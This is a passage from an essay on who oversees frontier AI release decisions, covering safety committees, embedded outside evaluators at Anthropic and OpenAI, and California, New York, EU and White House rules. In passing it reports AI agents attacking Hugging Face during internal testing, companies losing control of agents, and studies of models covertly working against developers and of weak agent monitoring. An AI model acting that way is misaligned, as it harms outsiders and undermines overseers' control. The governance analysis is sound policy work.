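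"As circumstances allow" could excuse almost anything, so Saunders sets limits. Some of the people deciding must have no conflict of interest. Secrecy requires a specific threat, not a general worry that enemies might learn something. He also distrusts the judgment of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. This concern would apply to much of a company's safety team. For example, an engineer who built the filters against hacking may be the best person to explain them but a poor judge of whether they are good enough.

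One reader would have put more weight on transparency. He argued that if the public knew what the models could do, how the company judged their safety and what it had found, ordinary pressures would prevent many of the worst outcomes. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements after Vox published them. But shame worked there because most people could see at once what was wrong. A technical report on a model's hacking skills would be less likely to have that effect, and the public would have no power to delay the release even after reading it.

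Another reader worried that broad groups have worse judgment. A company that answers to "the public" may start avoiding any statement that people could misunderstand, and eventually let only its publicists speak. On this view, the company would do better to answer to a small group that examines its conduct closely and lets outsiders see how. Saunders conceded that he might have been too idealistic.

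The objection is a good reason not to put a test result to a public vote, but a weaker reason to let the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. Parliament can set the Bank of England's goal without voting on each change in interest rates. Similarly, a broader body could set the risk limit, and a small expert committee could judge models against it.

### Does a veto need less justification than an approval?

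Releasing the model exposes the hospital patient to a danger she did not choose, while withholding it mostly leaves her and the company's customers as they were. Most people think endangering someone requires a stronger justification than not helping them. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct, since the company can release the model later but cannot undo an attack.

Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. If a release would probably prevent eleven attacks on hospitals and cause ten, he would hold it back, because a small error in the estimates could reverse the result. He first suggested that the benefits might need to be ten times the harm, but later withdrew that figure.

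This asymmetry means that a safety committee can hold back most releases without a public mandate, as long as it has authority inside the company and can give good reasons to the colleagues whose work it delays. But when the committee clears a model, it can only tell management that it sees no reason to stop. It cannot give permission on the patient's behalf, so a company that defends a harmful release by citing the committee's approval is claiming a power the committee doesn't have.

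The asymmetry has limits. Withholding a model can lead to deaths if the model would have helped hospitals repair their software before an attack. The company may not have wronged the victims as it would by arming the attackers, but a committee that ignored those deaths would be making a serious mistake. A committee can also use its veto to give orders. If it will allow a release only after the product team makes twenty changes, it is helping to design the product and needs to justify those changes too.

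Refusing can even increase the danger. A reader of Saunders's post imagined an American project with an 8% chance of losing control of its AI and a less careful Chinese project with a 50% chance. If the American project stopped and the Chinese one went ahead, the risk to everyone could be much higher. This is a serious objection to treating inaction as automatically safe. But the reader assumed that the percentages came from outsiders with access to both projects and nothing to gain. In practice, a company that wants to launch is likely to make its own estimate of how reckless its rival is.

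The argument also applies only when withholding a model keeps the danger away from the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so models that no customer can use may still harm outsiders. A company that cancels a launch but lets its own staff use the model has not removed the risk to the public, and it needs to justify the risk of internal use to them as well.

### Choosing who receives a powerful tool

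Companies increasingly restrict access to a model as a middle option between releasing it to everyone and withholding it. OpenAI did this with Astra's strongest hacking abilities, and Anthropic did it with Mythos Preview. Restricted access can be much safer than full release because defenders get time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

Suppose a company gives forty organisations a model that finds flaws in software. A large bank gets access and repairs its systems, but the company refuses a small hospital's application. Attackers who now find the bank too difficult may turn to the hospital. If somebody at one of the forty organisations leaks access, attackers could also use the model against the hospital, which never had the chance to use it for defence.

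Restricted release needs at least as much justification as a general approval, because the company exposes outsiders to some risk and also decides who gets protection from it. It has an obvious reason to choose large customers and business partners first, even if nobody intends to be unfair.

A safety committee's expertise does not help it much in deciding who should get a model first. Knowing how well the model can hack does not help anyone decide whether a hospital in a poor district should come before a bank with ten million customers. The company could publish its criteria, tell rejected applicants why it refused them, and let someone without a commercial interest review the refusals. It could also decide for itself whether the model is safe enough to share, but ask public health authorities to choose which hospitals get it first.

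### The company's product and the government's silence

The company can reply that it is free not to sell what it has made. Lazar's own theory gives this some support. He notes that a person who is loved has power over whoever loves them, but needs nobody's permission to decide whom to love in return. Some power comes with being free to run one's own life. Companies are not people, but customers generally have no right to a product that a company does not want to sell.

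A dispute in early 2026 tested this freedom. According to Abiri, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. US forces still used Claude during strikes on Iran in March, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

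Abiri praises Anthropic's resistance but thinks the military use of AI shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage. He would leave it to legislatures, treaties and the public. That seems right for the general rules. But officials who answered to an elected president wanted fewer limits than the company did, so decisions with a better democratic mandate won't always be more cautious. Anthropic's refusal also left the government free to buy from someone else or ask Congress for a law, so the company was declining to take part, not deciding for the country. It would have had much more control over what the government could do if nobody else could supply a comparable model.

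A company's freedom to withhold a model doesn't entitle it to release one that endangers the public. Rector (2021), in *Corporate Power*, argues that a corporation's power is never simply private, because the state creates corporations and gives them their powers. Under limited liability, for example, if a model causes more damage than its developer can pay for, the shareholders lose only what they invested and the victims bear the rest. But a bakery can be a corporation too, and nobody thinks it needs a public mandate for each new product. Rector's argument gives lawmakers good grounds to attach conditions to what companies do, but it doesn't show that every release needs lawmakers' approval.

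The company's best argument is that elected governments can attach those conditions whenever they like. Legislators decide how safe a car must be, and carmakers work within those rules without asking every pedestrian for consent. If lawmakers know about AI models and choose not to restrict them, a company can reasonably say it is acting within the limits a democracy has set.

Treating silence as consent works for cars because governments have studied road deaths for decades. With a new AI model, the company often knows far more about the danger than any legislator does, so silence is poor evidence of consent.

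Companies also influence whether lawmakers stay silent. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, originally included a new state office to advise the attorney general on advanced models. Saunders thought the office could have hired experts and represented the public in risky decisions. Anthropic successfully argued for removing it, saying that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller developers. Those were legitimate concerns, and Anthropic later judged the amended bill workable. But a company that helps remove a public body from a bill has a weaker case when it says no public body objected to its models.

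Anthropic had also argued that an approach based on liability should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". Saunders pointed out that they would put other people in peril too. A company that is wrong about the risk of attacks on hospitals may have to pay damages, but only after a patient has lost her treatment. If she is in Kenya, neither California's legislature nor Congress is accountable to her.

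## Do outside checks make internal safety decisions answerable?

The hospital patient cannot question the committee that released a model, but a few outsiders have recently gained ways to do so on the public's behalf. A team from METR now works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to let four research organisations examine parts of its work. California and the European Union require developers to explain how they manage severe risks. By Bovens's definition, though, a company is accountable to these outsiders only if it has to explain itself, they can question the explanation, and it may face consequences.

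### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years, usually shortly before release. They often get limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Developers have also controlled much of what the public hears about the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that it reported evaluators' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

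On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in a company long enough to see how it trains models and makes decisions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* recounts that he committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and offered evaluators "employee-like access".

METR's six-person team began work at Anthropic in October. The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It cannot see customer data or legally privileged documents, and normally cannot see the models' architecture.

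Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The details of Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture were "still being worked out" in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

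Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course. If METR finds that Anthropic approved a model on poor evidence, it can only report that finding.

Outside reviews can have some effect. After its first review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to make them in the public version. But reviews can come out months after the report, when customers may already have the model. METR published these reviews in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, according to its *Updates*.

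### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, each with a different assignment.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

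METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour late in training. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

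Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo published these terms itself.

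Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI hasn't approved that engineer as a contact, Apollo has to involve the company before it can discuss the claim properly with the engineer. Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. This option protects Apollo but not the engineer, who knows that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues in October after a dispute about sharing information.

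OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defence of starting small, but a weaker one of these particular limits, because Anthropic had given METR wider access a month earlier.

Even with generous access, outside investigators would need enough people and time to use it. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with only six days on site, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

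As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for internal safety authority. An assessor might show that a test was poor without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) knew this when it recommended a release. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to run an eight-week follow-up that covers how test results inform release decisions.

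Embedded evaluators could leave it to others to impose consequences, as public auditors do, but this works only if someone with power over the company acts on the evaluators' reports.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a frontier safety policy, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The policy must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. But the company chooses its own form of governance, and the act doesn't require a named safety executive, a veto or an independent audit.

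With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also sends the office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

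This last duty closes a gap that worried Stix, Pistillo and colleagues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts and found that most could cover models used only by a company's own staff, but often only if "deploy" is read in a particular way.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

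New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

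Both states therefore require developers to explain themselves and can punish those that don't, but neither act lets a regulator overrule a release decision because the company judged the risk badly.

California has tried to go further by using older laws. Its lawsuit of 16 November accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could constrain later decisions much more than a fine under SB 53 would.

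The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations each for OpenAI Group and the Foundation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court might count many more violations.

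The lawsuit has all three parts of accountability. OpenAI disclosed the incidents, the attorney general subpoenaed it, and a court may now impose consequences. But the lawsuit began four months after a widely publicized attack. The attorney general would have had much less reason to investigate a poor decision that had not yet hurt anybody.

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act gives a regulator more power. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

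A voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, for example to a board committee, particular executives and an internal auditor. Developers also give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. The first report of a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

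The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $68 billion, 3% would be about $2 billion.

A European regulator can overrule a company's decision to release a model, at least within the EU. But the company doesn't need the regulator's approval before release, and the regulator may need months to gather enough evidence to act. Withdrawing the model from the EU market would also do little to protect a hospital in Kenya if the model remained on sale there.

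### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This arrangement is close to the three lines model, and it could help at companies whose boards hear about AI safety only from management.

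But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would name someone to oversee it. If an auditor found that a safety group had ignored its own rules, the overseer could criticise the company but would have no power under the accord to fine it or stop a release.

The accord has already had some influence. OpenAI said its four embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The weaker promise may make it easier for a company to abandon the stronger one, because the company can point to the promise it has kept.

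### A model approved on weak evidence

Suppose a company's safety group has to decide in February 2027 whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company planned forty test sessions, but the software crashed in thirty, and the model gave no serious help in the other ten. The group writes that testing "found no evidence of danger" and clears the model, which goes on sale on 1 March. Nobody has lied, but people outside the group haven't heard about the crashes.

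Ten sessions are too few to show that the model won't give serious help. If it would do so in one session out of five, the chance of seeing no serious help in ten sessions is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In forty sessions, the chance would be about 0.01%.

The table follows this decision through each arrangement, assuming that the company sells the model in all these places.

| Arrangement | Who might learn of the crashes, and when? | What could they do? |
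|---|---|---|
| Evaluators on METR's terms at Anthropic | The evaluators, possibly before release, if they look at the biology tests | Warn the company and publish. They cannot delay the model |
| Assessors on OpenAI's November terms | Probably nobody, since none of the four assignments is about biological weapons | Nothing, unless OpenAI widened the scope |
| SB 53 | The attorney general, if an employee reports it. The public sees only a summary on 1 March | Sue if the company broke its own policy or misled the public, for up to $1 million per violation |
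| RAISE Act | New York officials, if someone tells them or an incident leads them to look | Seek a penalty. They cannot withdraw the model |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office, if the report it gets around release mentions the crashes or it asks for the test records | Evaluate the model, then have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| White House Accord | The outside auditor, at the next audit, if it covers the quality of evidence | Tell the company. The accord gives nobody the power to stop the model |

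The company would have a reasonable defence in California. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The group could say that it believed what it wrote. The company would be at greater legal risk if its policy required at least thirty completed sessions, because the attorney general could then point to a broken rule without having to prove that the group's judgement was poor.

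Anthropic's tiers create a different problem, because METR has the strongest right to publish, while SecureBio, which knows more about biological weapons, needs the company's permission. Anthropic could therefore block the evaluator most likely to understand why the crashes mattered from publishing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after its current review.

An outsider nearly always has to know what to ask for. The safety group could make this much easier by recording how many tests it planned, how many failed, and why it went ahead anyway. An evaluator or regulator could then find the problem in an afternoon.

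### Can the evaluators stay independent?

People have long worried that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. METR avoids the most obvious version of this problem because, according to its *Featured Research*, it doesn't accept payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so displeasing an AI company probably wouldn't threaten its finances.

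Evaluators can lose access as well as money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and few other companies have models as advanced to study, so an evaluator might soften a report to be invited back next year. Accenture has an additional conflict, since it helps businesses adopt AI and benefits when they trust it. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned this down, according to thezvi, but other evaluators might accept such an offer.

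METR has shown little sign of holding back so far. In October, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood researcher found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI still signed another agreement with METR the following month. But a company may tolerate criticism of a monitoring system, which it can fix, more easily than a finding that its chief executive overruled the safety staff.

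A regulator could remove much of the pressure by choosing the evaluators and setting the minimum access they receive. But companies could influence the regulator too. Anthropic, for example, shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing. Companies have useful knowledge to offer lawmakers, but they shouldn't be able to decide who checks them. Having several authorities helps, because a company that wins over Congress may still have to answer to the European Commission.

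### Secrets and paperwork

The companies have good reason to worry about secrecy. An evaluator who works with several developers could accidentally pass one company's ideas to another. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Some of Anthropic's precautions deal with this without hiding much from the evaluators. The METR team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Redactions keep secrets out of the published report, but the evaluators still see most of the evidence. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo can talk to are harder to defend on these grounds, because they affect what Apollo finds out as well as what it publishes.

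OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that the SAG never saw a test result, which wouldn't help attackers. A fixed deadline of, say, thirty days would give the company time to repair a flaw without letting it delay the report indefinitely.

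Outside checks can also make a company's own judgement worse. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its published policy, so a careful lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the legally enforceable document covers one of the main dangers less fully than the company's voluntary policy does.

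Audits could also encourage the box-ticking that Dekker warned about. In the case of the forty sessions, a form with a box for "biology tests carried out" would have made the decision look better than it was.

Outsiders can discourage this by checking the evidence as well as the forms. An evaluator could pick a few approvals each year without warning, rerun one important test from each, and publish how often it reached the same result. Tidying its files would not prepare a safety group for that. A group that knew someone might repeat the biology test would have a good reason to finish the other thirty sessions first.
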